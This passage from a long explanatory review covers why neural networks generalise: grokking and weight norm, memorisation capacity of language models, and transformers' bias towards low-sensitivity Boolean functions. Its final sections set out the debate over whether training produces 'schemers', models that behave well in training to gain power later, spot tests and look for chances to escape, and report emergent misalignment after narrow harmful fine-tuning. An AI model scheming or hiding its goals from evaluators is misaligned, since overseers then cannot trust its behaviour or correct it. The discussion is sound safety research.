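So the jump marks the end of a gradual process, and the rule was in place well before it. However, calculating the measures requires knowing the final mechanism, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when a network would grok.

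### Competition between two circuits

Nanda and colleagues thought that weight decay drove the change, because the rule needs smaller weights than the memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a theory that makes predictions.

One proposed explanation of grokking is that the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can each fit the training data, but only one of them generalises. Once the network gets every training answer right, it can still lower the usual loss by raising the scores of the right answers, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The more efficient circuit reaches the same scores with a smaller weight norm, so the total loss falls if that circuit grows at the other's expense. Grokking follows when the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower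 to learn.

A memorising circuit should become less efficient as the dataset grows, because it has to store each new example, whereas a circuit that has learned the rule needs no change. Varma and colleagues measured the effect on memorisation by training networks on random answers. As the dataset grew, these networks needed a larger weight norm to reach the same scores. The norm required by networks that had learned the rule stayed the same.

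There should then be a critical dataset size below which memorising needs a smaller weight norm than generalising. This is the same trade-off as in Marty and colleagues' formula, with weight norm in place of bits. The theory led to a surprising prediction, that a network which has already grokked should go back to memorising if training continues on a small enough part of its data. Varma and colleagues found this and called it ungrokking. Test accuracy fell from perfect to nearly zero around a certain dataset size. The strength of the weight decay did not affect where this drop occurred, as the theory also implied.

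Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally matched, and a network might end up with a mixture. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six settled at an intermediate accuracy, in one case 83%. These results support the theory more weakly, because it allowed such mixtures but did not require them.

These predictions are the best evidence that a preference for one kind of simplicity, a small weight norm for a given output, can determine whether a network memorises or generalises. The theory's main gap, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that it depends on weight decay, but networks sometimes grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker preference.

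### Challenges to the weight-norm account

Like Varma and colleagues, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) gave weight norm the central role in explaining grokking. In *Omnigrok*, they argued that training loss is low at any large enough norm, while test loss is low only in a middle range. On this account, a network with large weights can fit its training data immediately but generalises only after its weights shrink. By changing the weight norm, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic.

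Later experiments showed that grokking can occur without shrinking weights. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained without weight decay learned modular arithmetic while their weight norm rose throughout. This contradicts the claim that the norm has to fall, but does not explain why so many earlier networks had failed to grok without weight decay.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces those failures to rounding errors. The paper finds that once the network fits the training data, further training mostly scales up all the scores together. This lowers the loss but changes none of the answers, so the network makes little progress towards the rule. Eventually the gaps between scores become too large for the computer's arithmetic to handle accurately. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷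 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. A wrong answer whose score is 16 below that of the right one contributes e⁻¹⁶, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is lost. When the contributions of all the wrong answers are lost, the computed loss is exactly zero and learning stops.

Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing the exponential in the loss with a function that grows more slowly. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113, which had stayed at chance level without weight decay, now grokked, again with rising weight norms. A second change removed the part of each training step that only scales the weights up or down. This eliminated the delay, and one transformer reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. They conclude that weight decay works mainly by preventing this scaling and the rounding errors that follow.

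The experiment shows that the weights do not have to shrink, but it does not quite rule out the efficiency theory. That theory depends on the size of the scores relative to the norm, and this ratio can improve while the norm grows. Prieto and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent tends to increase such a ratio in a broad class of networks, even after the networks fit all the data. This tendency could plausibly be the extra preference that Varma and colleagues guessed at.

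*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) argues that weight norm matters because a step of a given length changes a network with small weights more than one with large weights. Shrinking the weights therefore acts like raising the learning rate. In its experiments, networks held at a fixed norm generalised quickly and consistently, while networks whose norm could vary needed strong weight decay to do the same.

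Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. In their small networks, which added modulo 59, the weight norm at the moment of grokking was always close to 55 for a given strength of weight decay. But grokking did not require a norm near 55. When they rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value, the networks grokked at every value they tried for this task, but at very different times.

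| Weight norm held at | Compared with free training | Median steps until grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 15% lower | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | same | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 15% higher | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 30% higher | 27,925 |

None of the networks held at the highest norm had grokked by 20,000 steps, and the researchers had earlier taken this to mean that a high norm prevents grokking. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the wait by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, much less than the nearly nineteenfold difference in the table. The effect of the norm mostly disappeared in a transformer with layer normalisation, a component that rescales the internal signals and so makes the size of most weights irrelevant. Most language models have such a component, so the result may not apply to them.

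The same group has published two other accounts. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that all ten networks grokked at each weight-decay strength between 0.1 and 1, but none did at 0.01 or below, or at 5. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compares networks with matched norms and concludes that a collapse in the entropy of the network's internal representation, rather than a change in norm, immediately precedes generalisation. The question still seems open, since the group's own papers differ in emphasis.

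Grokking does not require a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. They suggest that it can occur in any model where both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. This explanation is broader than the weight-norm account, and harder to test until someone specifies how to measure complexity.

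### How many bits a language model memorises

Language models also have critical dataset sizes. *How much do language models memorize?* (John Morris and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such models can store by adapting the random-label test and training them on random sequences of tokens. Nothing about one sequence helps to predict another, so any improvement over chance is memorisation, which can be measured in bits. A token chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities takes 11 bits to record, so a sequence of 64 tokens takes 704. If a trained model gives every token in the sequence a probability of one half, recording the sequence with the model's help takes only 64 bits, and the model has memorised the other 640.

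As the researchers added sequences, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off. Across models from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits did not store memorised data.

Memorisation is harder to measure in real text, because a model can predict part of a passage from its general knowledge of language. Morris and colleagues therefore counted as memorised only the bits that a model saved beyond what a stronger reference model could predict. The models memorised most of the information in small datasets. Once the data held more information than a model could store, the amount memorised per passage fell and performance on new text began to improve. Double descent appeared at the same point. Morris and colleagues suggest that a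 full model has to save space by using the same information for several passages, which means learning what they have in common. They call this change grokking, although it comes with more data rather than longer training.

By this measure, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, or thousands of gigabytes, so they can memorise only a small part of their training text, such as passages that occur many times. This may be another reason studies of such models seldom find a double-descent peak.

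However, limited capacity cannot explain why the image networks of Zhang and colleagues generalised. If their small Inception stored as much per weight as these language models, its 1.65 million weights would hold about 5.9 million bits, some 36 times as many as 50,000 random labels require. The network generalised when trained on the true labels, even though it had ample room to memorise them all.

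## Transformers and low-sensitivity functions (from late 2022)

The transformers that grokked modular arithmetic memorised their training examples long before they learned the rule. That rule has a short description but high sensitivity, meaning that its output often changes when one part of the input changes. In November 2022, Bhattamishra and colleagues tested whether transformers generally favour functions of low sensitivity, whose output seldom changes when one input bit flips.

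The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which transformers have largely replaced in language processing. An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a running memory. A transformer processes all the positions together, and a mechanism called attention lets each position collect information from the others. LSTMs learn parity and some other artificial languages more easily than transformers do, so it was puzzling that transformers did better on real text. They thought a stronger bias towards simple functions might partly explain this.

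### Random weights and random labels

The first experiment used untrained networks. The researchers gave transformers and LSTMs of many sizes random weights, as Valle Pérez and colleagues had done with fully connected networks, and measured each network's average sensitivity per input bit, which is about 1/2 for a random function. Most inputs were 20 bits long, though lengths ranged from 5 to 200. With weights between −10 and 10, most transformers scored very low, while LSTMs scored higher but still below a random function. With the smaller weights normally used to start training, both scored low, with transformers somewhat lower.

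Parity on five bits shows how large the difference can be. In samples of ten million random networks of each type, about one in 30,000 small LSTMs computed parity, and no transformers did. Sampling uniformly from all functions of five bits would produce parity less than once in two billion draws.

In the second experiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks fitted every label. These labels carry no information about the other trillion or so strings, so a network's outputs on those strings reflect its own bias. Sensitivity rose gradually during training in both kinds of network, but the transformers ended much less sensitive than the LSTMs.

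### Parity on 4 bits and on 40

The third experiment used sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the input bits. The network has to learn which bits matter and how they determine the output. For the parity tasks, the researchers trained networks on 30,000 strings of 40 bits each. In some runs they flipped some of the training labels, but they always tested on correct labels.

| Task | Transformers, new strings | LSTMs, new strings |
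|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | Poor | Good |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 40 | Near perfect | About 50% |
| The same, with 5% to 20% of labels wrong | Near perfect | About 50% |
| Majority of 5 bits out of 50 to 200, with 10% to 30% wrong | Near perfect | Below 75% for longer strings |
| Random function of 5 bits out of 50, with 10% wrong | Perfect on all ten datasets | Mostly below 75% |

The LSTMs fitted all of their training labels on the sparse tasks, including the wrong ones. The transformers learned the rule without memorising the wrong labels, so their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, for example near 90% with 10% noise. Some began to fit the wrong labels after much longer training.

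The two parity tasks help separate sensitivity from description length. Parity of all 40 bits has the shorter description, because describing the sparse version also requires specifying which 4 bits count, and choosing among the 91,390 possibilities takes another 16 or 17 bits. But full parity has a sensitivity of 40, while sparse parity has a sensitivity of 4. The transformers did better on sparse parity, the less sensitive function, even though its description is longer. An LSTM can compute full parity by storing a single bit and flipping it at every 1, but for sparse parity it also has to track its position in the string.

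With 1,000 training strings, the transformers overfitted on sparse parity in every run, though 2,500 could be enough. They did not generalise well on functions that depended on 5 bits out of 100. The LSTMs could learn sparse parity on strings of up to 20 bits, and they performed similarly to the transformers when the strings varied in length. Bhattamishra and colleagues also say that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain the transformers' success on sparse functions. The bias had led them to compare the two networks, but they could not say why the LSTMs overfitted.

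### Why attention makes parity hard

The way attention combines information suggests a reason for the bias. Each position takes a weighted average of signals from all positions, with weights that add up to 1, so flipping a single bit usually has little effect. If the weights are spread evenly over 1,000 bits, one flip moves the average by about a thousandth. If they are concentrated on a few positions, flipping one of those bits can change the average a lot, but flipping any of the others barely changes it.

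Flipping any single bit of an input changes its parity. A transformer could in principle compute parity from the average of the bits, which is the share of ones, but with 1,000 bits the right answer changes every time that share moves by 0.001. The network therefore has to give opposite answers for nearly identical averages.

Layer normalisation makes this possible. It subtracts the mean from a position's internal signals and divides the result by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.001, differences are magnified 1,000 times. If a slight change in the weights raises it to 0.01, the magnification falls to 100 times and the network no longer separates odd from even.

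Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, turned this into a theorem about sharpness. They measured sharpness as the average squared change in a network's output after a tiny random change to its weights. For a transformer whose outputs are −1 and +1, and whose layers are wide compared with their number, sharpness on very long inputs is at least about

average sensitivity / number of input bits.

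For parity this ratio is 1, which equals the squared change if every output dropped to 0. For majority, sensitivity grows only as the square root of the input length, so the ratio shrinks towards zero. The ratio also shrinks towards zero for a function that copies the first bit, so the theorem puts no real constraint on the network in either case.

The researchers also trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and for copying the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. When a transformer learned parity on 25 bits, its sharpness jumped at the same moment that its loss suddenly dropped. A solution this sharp occupies little of the weight space, so a random draw is unlikely to hit it, and training may have trouble finding it too. The theorem covers only the claim about random draws, because it describes the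 loss around a solution and not the path that training takes.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied volume in parameter space directly. They examined sensitivity on individual strings because an average doesn't show how it varies between them. They proved that for long enough inputs, almost every random transformer has some strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. A function chosen uniformly at random has at least one such string only about 63% of the time. Parity has none, so the transformers that compute it at every length take up zero volume in parameter space.

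But copying the first bit has no such strings either, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. The theorem therefore rules out one of the simplest functions, along with every sparse parity, although transformers learn these at moderate lengths. Kövér and colleagues show an even more extreme result for ordinary layer normalisation, which adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, a fixed transformer cannot compute any function with a fixed level of confidence on very long inputs, unless the function always gives the same answer. Results about unlimited length are a poor guide to which functions a transformer will learn on 40 bits, so the experiments are better evidence on that question.

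### When the noise is in the inputs

A network that learns a low-sensitivity function also tolerates errors in its inputs. If each bit flips with probability p, the chance that the function's answer changes is at most p times its average sensitivity. For example, if each bit has a 1% chance of flipping and the average sensitivity is 4, the answer changes at most 4% of the time. This helps explain why transformers trained on clean data cope well with noisy inputs, as *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reported.

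In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string, flipped some of the string's bits, and trained networks on the altered strings. They then tested whether the networks had learned the original function.

As an example of what can go wrong, suppose the true rule for two bits is "answer 1 only if both bits are 1", and each bit then flips with probability 0.3.

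| Noisy input | Chance that the clean input was 11 | True rule's answer | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 49% | 1 | 0 |
| 10 or 01 | 21% | 0 | 0 |
| 00 | 9% | 0 | 0 |

Always answering 0 is right for 75% of the noisy examples, while the true rule is right for 74.5%. On clean inputs, the true rule is always right and the constant answer is still right only 75% of the time. The noisy data therefore slightly favour the wrong function, and so does a bias towards low sensitivity, because the constant has sensitivity 0 and the true rule has sensitivity 1. Flipping 30% of the labels instead would not cause this problem, because the input 11 would still have the label 1 in 70% of cases and the true rule would remain the best one.

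Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because computing either function on the noisy input is the best way to predict its value on the clean input. For a parity of 4 bits, each with a 10% chance of being flipped, the noisy string has the same parity as the clean one about 70% of the time, so its parity is still the best guess. On sparse majorities of this kind, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned a parity of 4 bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs.

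Transformers did worse on most functions. Peters and colleagues trained them on 3,200 random sparse functions of ten-bit strings, with flip rates of up to 30%. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but often did badly on clean ones. The most accurate rule for the noisy data was never more sensitive than the true function and was usually less sensitive. Any learner that minimises error on noisy data would prefer that rule, so this doesn't show that simplicity bias caused the failures.

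To isolate the bias, the researchers looked for a function with a simpler rival that was almost equally accurate. They chose one that depends on eight bits and gives 1 when exactly three or four of them are 1. When each bit has a 20% chance of being flipped, the best rule for the noisy data is a rival that also gives 1 when exactly two bits are 1. The rival is right on 62.4% of noisy strings and the true function on 62.0%, but the rival has a sensitivity of about 2.6, compared with 3.5 for the true function. Transformers moved towards the rival, while LSTMs mostly memorised the training data.

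Adding a reward for sensitivity to the training objective allowed transformers to learn the true function, but only for a narrow range of reward strengths. It failed when the task was to compute the majority of 4 bits out of 30, where the simpler rule was much more accurate. The result doesn't show how much of the original failure came from the transformers' own bias, because the simpler rule also had a small advantage in the data. The noise was heavy, and at flip rates below about 10%, the true function was usually the best rule for the noisy data as well.

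### Transformers and perceptrons on larger parities

Paren's *Sometimes less is more* (October 2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons on parities of half the bits in a string. Up to 40% of the training labels were wrong. The transformers tolerated this label noise better, while the perceptrons handled longer strings better and gained more from extra data.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the perceptron, and only the transformer used dropout and weight decay. Arpit and colleagues had found that dropout greatly reduces the fitting of random labels, so dropout may explain some of the transformer's tolerance.

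The study also shows that a transformer can fail on parity because training is too short. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on noiseless parities in 18-bit strings with 10,000 training steps and with 1.25 steps per training example.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test | Scaled steps: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
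| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With a fixed number of steps, the transformer memorised the smallest dataset and could not fit the largest. With 100,000 steps, it learned the rule perfectly from the largest dataset. More varied data had slowed training, so poor accuracy after a fixed number of steps is weak evidence about which functions a network prefers.

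Another result counts against the idea that the transformers' bias is only towards low sensitivity. From 8,000 examples, both kinds of network reliably learned the parity of 8 bits in a 16-bit string, and predicted nearly all of the other 57,000 or so strings correctly. Flipping a single bit changes this function's output half the time, as it does for a typical random function, so the function isn't simple as measured by sensitivity. It has a short description, though, because it is one of only 12,870 such parities. Paren counts this as simplicity bias helping the networks, but simplicity here has to be measured by something other than sensitivity.

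### From bit strings to language

The evidence for a difference between the architectures is weaker on real text. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and estimated sensitivity by replacing words at random and seeing how often the prediction changed. Sensitivity again rose during training. The transformers had ended up less sensitive than the LSTMs on random bit strings, but they did not on the reviews. The researchers list this among the results that do not support their hypothesis, and suggest that transformers may have become common for other reasons, such as efficient training and the ability to connect distant words.

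A low-sensitivity bias probably suits many language tasks, since a few words often determine whether a review is positive. But in arithmetic and logic, changing one symbol can change the answer. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that small changes to a reasoning problem can greatly change a model's performance, and that researchers often attribute this to shortcuts. Peters and colleagues suggest that errors in training text could make exact rules like those of arithmetic and logic harder to learn, but they tested only bit strings with independent flips.

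Language models can also get around the difficulty with parity by writing out intermediate steps. If a model records the parity of the bits so far, each new step depends only on the last result and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to do this and found that sharpness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits. So a function that is hard to compute in one pass may be easy for a model that works step by step. Their theorem also concerns encoders, in which every position can draw on every other. Most large language models are decoders, in which a position can draw only on earlier ones, and Hahn and Rofin left open whether the same limits apply to them.

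Goldblum and colleagues provide the evidence closest to large language models. In their 2023 paper, which also used networks as compressors, they reported that trained language models assign more probability to sequences of low complexity, and that even untrained models with random weights do so. A trained model could have learned this preference from the regular patterns in its training text, but an untrained one can only get it from its design and the distribution of its weights. However, they measured the complexity of the sequences a model produces, not how sensitive its answers are to changes in the input. A model can prefer regular sequences and still respond sharply to a single changed word, so this finding supports a bias towards short descriptions in language models but does not confirm the low-sensitivity bias found on bit strings.

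## Counting arguments about AI goals (from 2023)

Since 2023, researchers have also drawn on these experiments in a debate about the goals that a future AI system might acquire in training, which are much harder to measure than sensitivity. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether training might produce a "schemer", a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. He put the chance at about 25% for a model that is somewhat more capable than people, pursues goals coherently and understands its own training.

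The problem has the same form as the half-filled table of 128 rows. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins in each episode, or round of the task. Several kinds of model would collect them:

| What the model wants | Why it collects coins in training |
|---|---|
| Gold coins | They are what it wants |
| Anything made of gold | The only gold things in training are coins |
| Reward for the episode | Coins bring reward |
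| As many paperclips as possible, for all time (a schemer) | Good performance may protect its goal from further training and bring it power later |

If all four earn the same reward, only the inductive bias of training can favour one over another.

### Two counting arguments

In Carlsmith's "strict" counting argument, the first three models need rather specific goals, closely tied to coins or reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because power helps with nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer. The argument assumes that scheming works, which Carlsmith doubts in places. For example, training might continue to change a schemer's goals however well it behaves.

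Carlsmith does not rely on the strict version, because SGD might favour one kind of model as a whole. Similarly, someone in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it. Carlsmith also calculates that if there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio he made up for illustration, and each step of gradient descent halved the options, 100 extra steps would be enough to offset the difference. A large training run may take more than a million steps. The extra steps could only have this effect if schemers did slightly worse in training or SGD were biased against them.

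Carlsmith is persuaded by the "hazy" version of the counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids it. The number of goals still matters. Carlsmith would not give the same weight to the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises. He admits that the argument is "not especially principled".

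### Could schemers have simpler goals?

A separate argument is based on simplicity bias. Because so many goals can motivate scheming, some of them are probably simpler than any goal that would make a non-schemer perform well. If SGD favours simple solutions, it might therefore favour schemers.

Carlsmith complains that people who make this argument seldom say what they mean by "simple". They may mean the length of a program that does what the network does, or the number of weights the network needs to do it. Some call a goal simple because it is likely, which makes the argument circular. He mostly uses the number of weights, since a network that saves weights on one thing can use the spare ones to earn more reward elsewhere. He mentions the experiments with random networks and Boolean functions as possible evidence of a further bias, though he had not looked into them closely.

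He doubts that the saving is large. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, or one-millionth of the total. But a schemer needs these concepts too, because it has to understand what its trainers want. It saves only the weights needed to connect a concept to its motivation, as if by a pointer. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, a pointer needs at most about 50 bits on average. At one weight per bit, the pointer takes up one part in 20 billion of the model.

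Whether 50 bits is a small saving depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity matters only because spare weights help the model earn reward, the saving is negligible. But if SGD finds functions about as often as random weights produce them, and each extra bit of description halves that probability, saving 50 bits makes a solution 2^50, or about 10^15, times as likely. By the same reasoning, anything extra that a schemer needs makes it less likely. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking for a chance to escape, and if this takes 60 bits, it more than cancels the 50-bit saving. Carlsmith focuses mainly on the computing time that the schemer's extra reasoning takes, though he notes that it might also take extra weights. He guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

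Carlsmith also points out that if SGD selected the simplest long-term goal regardless of the training task, a model trained to collect coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. He is sceptical of this strange prediction, partly because he thinks the path that training takes probably matters.

### Four-digit addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody that uses counting to predict that neural networks will overfit. A network needs a fairly specific function to generalise, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so one should expect SGD to select one of them. Experiments since 2014 have shown that this old worry about large networks is largely mistaken.

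Their example is the addition of two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 10,000² = 10^8 possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998. A function gives one answer to each problem, so the number of functions is

19,999^(10^8) ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828.

Recording a typical one takes about 179 megabytes. According to Belrose and Pope, Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 992 of these problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is

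19,999^(10^8 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

A function picked at random from this set gets about one in 19,999 of the other problems right. Belrose and Pope report that the share of functions with more than 50% accuracy was too small for their software to calculate. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly one in 10^185,000,000. They also report that networks do generalise on this task, although anyone who gave all the functions equal probability would be practically certain that the network would fail on new problems.

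They also note that the parody predicts worse results for wider networks, because these can express more functions, but wider networks usually do better. One cannot defend the parody by supposing that networks are unable to represent the bad functions, because poisoned networks do represent them.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility should get the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. They argue that the rule works for coins and dice because people make them fair. They reject the hazy argument for the same reason, since there are also "lots of ways" to overfit. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

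Their parody of the simplicity argument is less convincing. They propose that an overfitting network could be very simple, for example by giving the same answer to every problem outside the training set. But such a network would still have to store the 992 training answers, which takes about 14,000 bits unless it uses the rule for addition. That rule fits on one line, so a bias towards short descriptions favours addition. A schemer needs no such list, because its good behaviour in training follows from its goal and its understanding of the situation.

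### Ignorance about the bias

Carlsmith replied that it would have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight before seeing the evidence. He argued that learning that networks do not overfit is little evidence about scheming unless the same bias affects both. In his analogy, Bob's city has far more cinemas than golf courses, and Bob goes golfing. This shows that he likes golf, but it doesn't help much in predicting where he will have dinner.

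Ruling out schemers would require naming the property that SGD favours and showing that schemers lack it. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but the argument then returns to whether schemers are simple. This seems a fair reply to the claim that counting arguments provide no evidence, but it does not support any particular probability. A figure of 25% is as hard to derive from the experiments as 0.1%.

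Belrose and Pope do offer some evidence about the bias itself. Networks tend to learn functions that change slowly with their input, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. However, the size of a change in the input depends on how the network represents that input. If a model already has a strong internal signal for "this is a test", a switch in behaviour based on that signal is simple by almost any measure. Transformers have also learned some quite sensitive functions, such as the parity of 8 bits out of 16. So the evidence counts mainly against schemers that would have to combine many faint clues.

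### Counting functions or algorithms

Evan Hubinger, a researcher whose earlier version of the argument Carlsmith had covered, raised a different objection in the discussion of the essay. He agreed that counting functions does not work, but said he had never meant to count them. He argued that one should count algorithms, or the weight settings that implement them, and that a simple function has many more of these than a complicated one.

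Suppose a program file has room for 1,000 bits. A general rule takes up 100 bits and the computer ignores the rest, so 2^900 different files contain the rule. A program that stores the training answers takes up 600 bits, and the remaining 400 determine what it does on new inputs, so there are 2^400 such files. These may compute up to 2^400 different functions, while the files containing the rule all compute the same one. Yet the files containing the rule outnumber those that store the answers by a factor of 2^500.

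A count that weights each function by its share of the weight space predicts that networks generalise, so the addition example does not refute it. The volume hypothesis and the experiments on random networks rely on the same kind of count.

But schemers no longer automatically outnumber honest programs. In the discussion of the essay, one commenter imagined a program that takes as its goal whatever random bits follow the words "the goal is". This program uses no bits to specify a goal, whereas a program with the intended goal needs bits to describe it. If describing the goal takes 50 bits and the machinery for scheming takes 30 more than honest behaviour does, there are 2^20 times as many schemers. If the machinery takes 70 more, honest programs outnumber schemers by the same factor. The count therefore cannot be separated from the simplicity argument, and it depends on quantities that nobody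 in the exchange could supply. Hubinger accepted that it is hard to draw a conclusion about deception from a realistic distribution over weights.

The 2026 post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compares the choice of what to count to Bertrand's paradox. The paradox involves an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) picked at random. The chance that the chord is longer than the triangle's side is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats different possibilities as equally likely, so "at random" has no meaning until someone says how the chord is chosen.

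A commenter objected that goals friendly to humans would be rare in almost any reasonable choice of space. The post's author replied that this is just a counting argument about counting arguments. The author accepts that such arguments give some evidence, but thinks they give less when the chosen space is further from how developers train these systems. For neural networks, volume in weight space is at least closer to the training process than a list of conceivable goals is.

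### Can one count goals at all?

Belrose and Pope also question whether a network has a goal that one could count separately from its behaviour. They argue that the network learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and that people describe some of these habits as pursuing a goal.

They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Although the system could be described as having the goal of avoiding lawsuits, they expect that with a very large number of proposals it would choose plans that the classifier merely rates as safe, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They do not expect it to choose blackmail, because the classifier's training plans differ in more ordinary ways.

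Carlsmith agrees that scheming is less plausible if models have goals only in such a loose sense. But he thinks some human goals are more than a convenient description. Someone who buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there represents the goal and how the ticket helps achieve it. If future models plan in this way, it makes sense to ask which goal training gave them. However, listing the possible goals still does not show how likely each one is.

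### Tests that a schemer would pass

The experiments refute the idea that SGD picks uniformly among the functions that fit the training data. But most of them measured error on new data from the same source. A schemer and an honest model should both do well on such data, so low test error is no evidence against scheming.

Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and others in which performance in training predicted performance on test sets that looked fairly different. This is useful evidence about ordinary errors, but a capable schemer would also do well on an unfamiliar test if it recognised that it was being tested.

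The essay's readers discussed one experiment that comes closer to testing goals. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training episodes corrected this. Many odd goals would also have fitted those episodes, so the agent's bias must have favoured something close to the intended one.

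The data could correct the agent because the two goals led to different behaviour in training. A successful schemer would behave like an honest model in every training episode, so extra examples of good behaviour would fit both models' goals equally well. The game-playing agent knew nothing about its own training and could not have schemed, so its result shows which goal training favours in the easier case, where the goals lead to different behaviour.

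### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Language models provide more direct evidence of how training on a narrow set of examples affects behaviour elsewhere. Suppose researchers fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, and the new examples all contain harmful answers on one subject. The model could fit these examples by giving harmful answers on that subject only, or by becoming harmful in general. The two solutions differ only in how the model answers on other subjects.

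Models trained to be harmful on one subject often become harmful more generally, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, report that experts surveyed before the first results were published found them highly unexpected. This suggests that even specialists have poor intuitions about which solutions are simple for a large model. If the model already has a general notion of harmful behaviour, "be harmful" is arguably a shorter instruction than "be harmful on this subject and otherwise behave as before".

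Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, repeated one narrow fine-tuning with different learning schedules to look for a narrower solution, one that fitted the examples equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere. They found no strong case of a run with better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. This would be expected if training tends towards the broad solution, but a narrow one may still exist that changes to the learning schedule do not reach.

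Their other results suggest that the preference comes from the model's earlier training. The misbehaviour affected some test questions more than others, and the researchers could predict this pattern from the model's internal signals on those questions before the narrow fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also shifted the signals for training and test questions in partly similar directions. Earlier training had therefore already influenced how far the harmful behaviour would spread, and a count of possible functions or goals would leave that influence out.

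These experiments show that a model can fit narrow examples well and still behave in unwanted ways elsewhere, which makes it hard to accept Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalising "the way humans want". They do not show a preference for scheming, because the models gave harmful answers that tests could detect, while a schemer would try to pass the tests.

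The effect may also be less stable than the first reports implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) again produced broad misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but found that it was very sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once. Most of this quick recovery was a response to differences in answer length rather than a preference for good behaviour, much like the reliance on shortcut features in image data. When the researchers made the answers similar in length without changing their meaning, they could switch the models between misaligned and aligned repeatedly.

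## Whether simplicity explains generalisation (the dispute to 2026)

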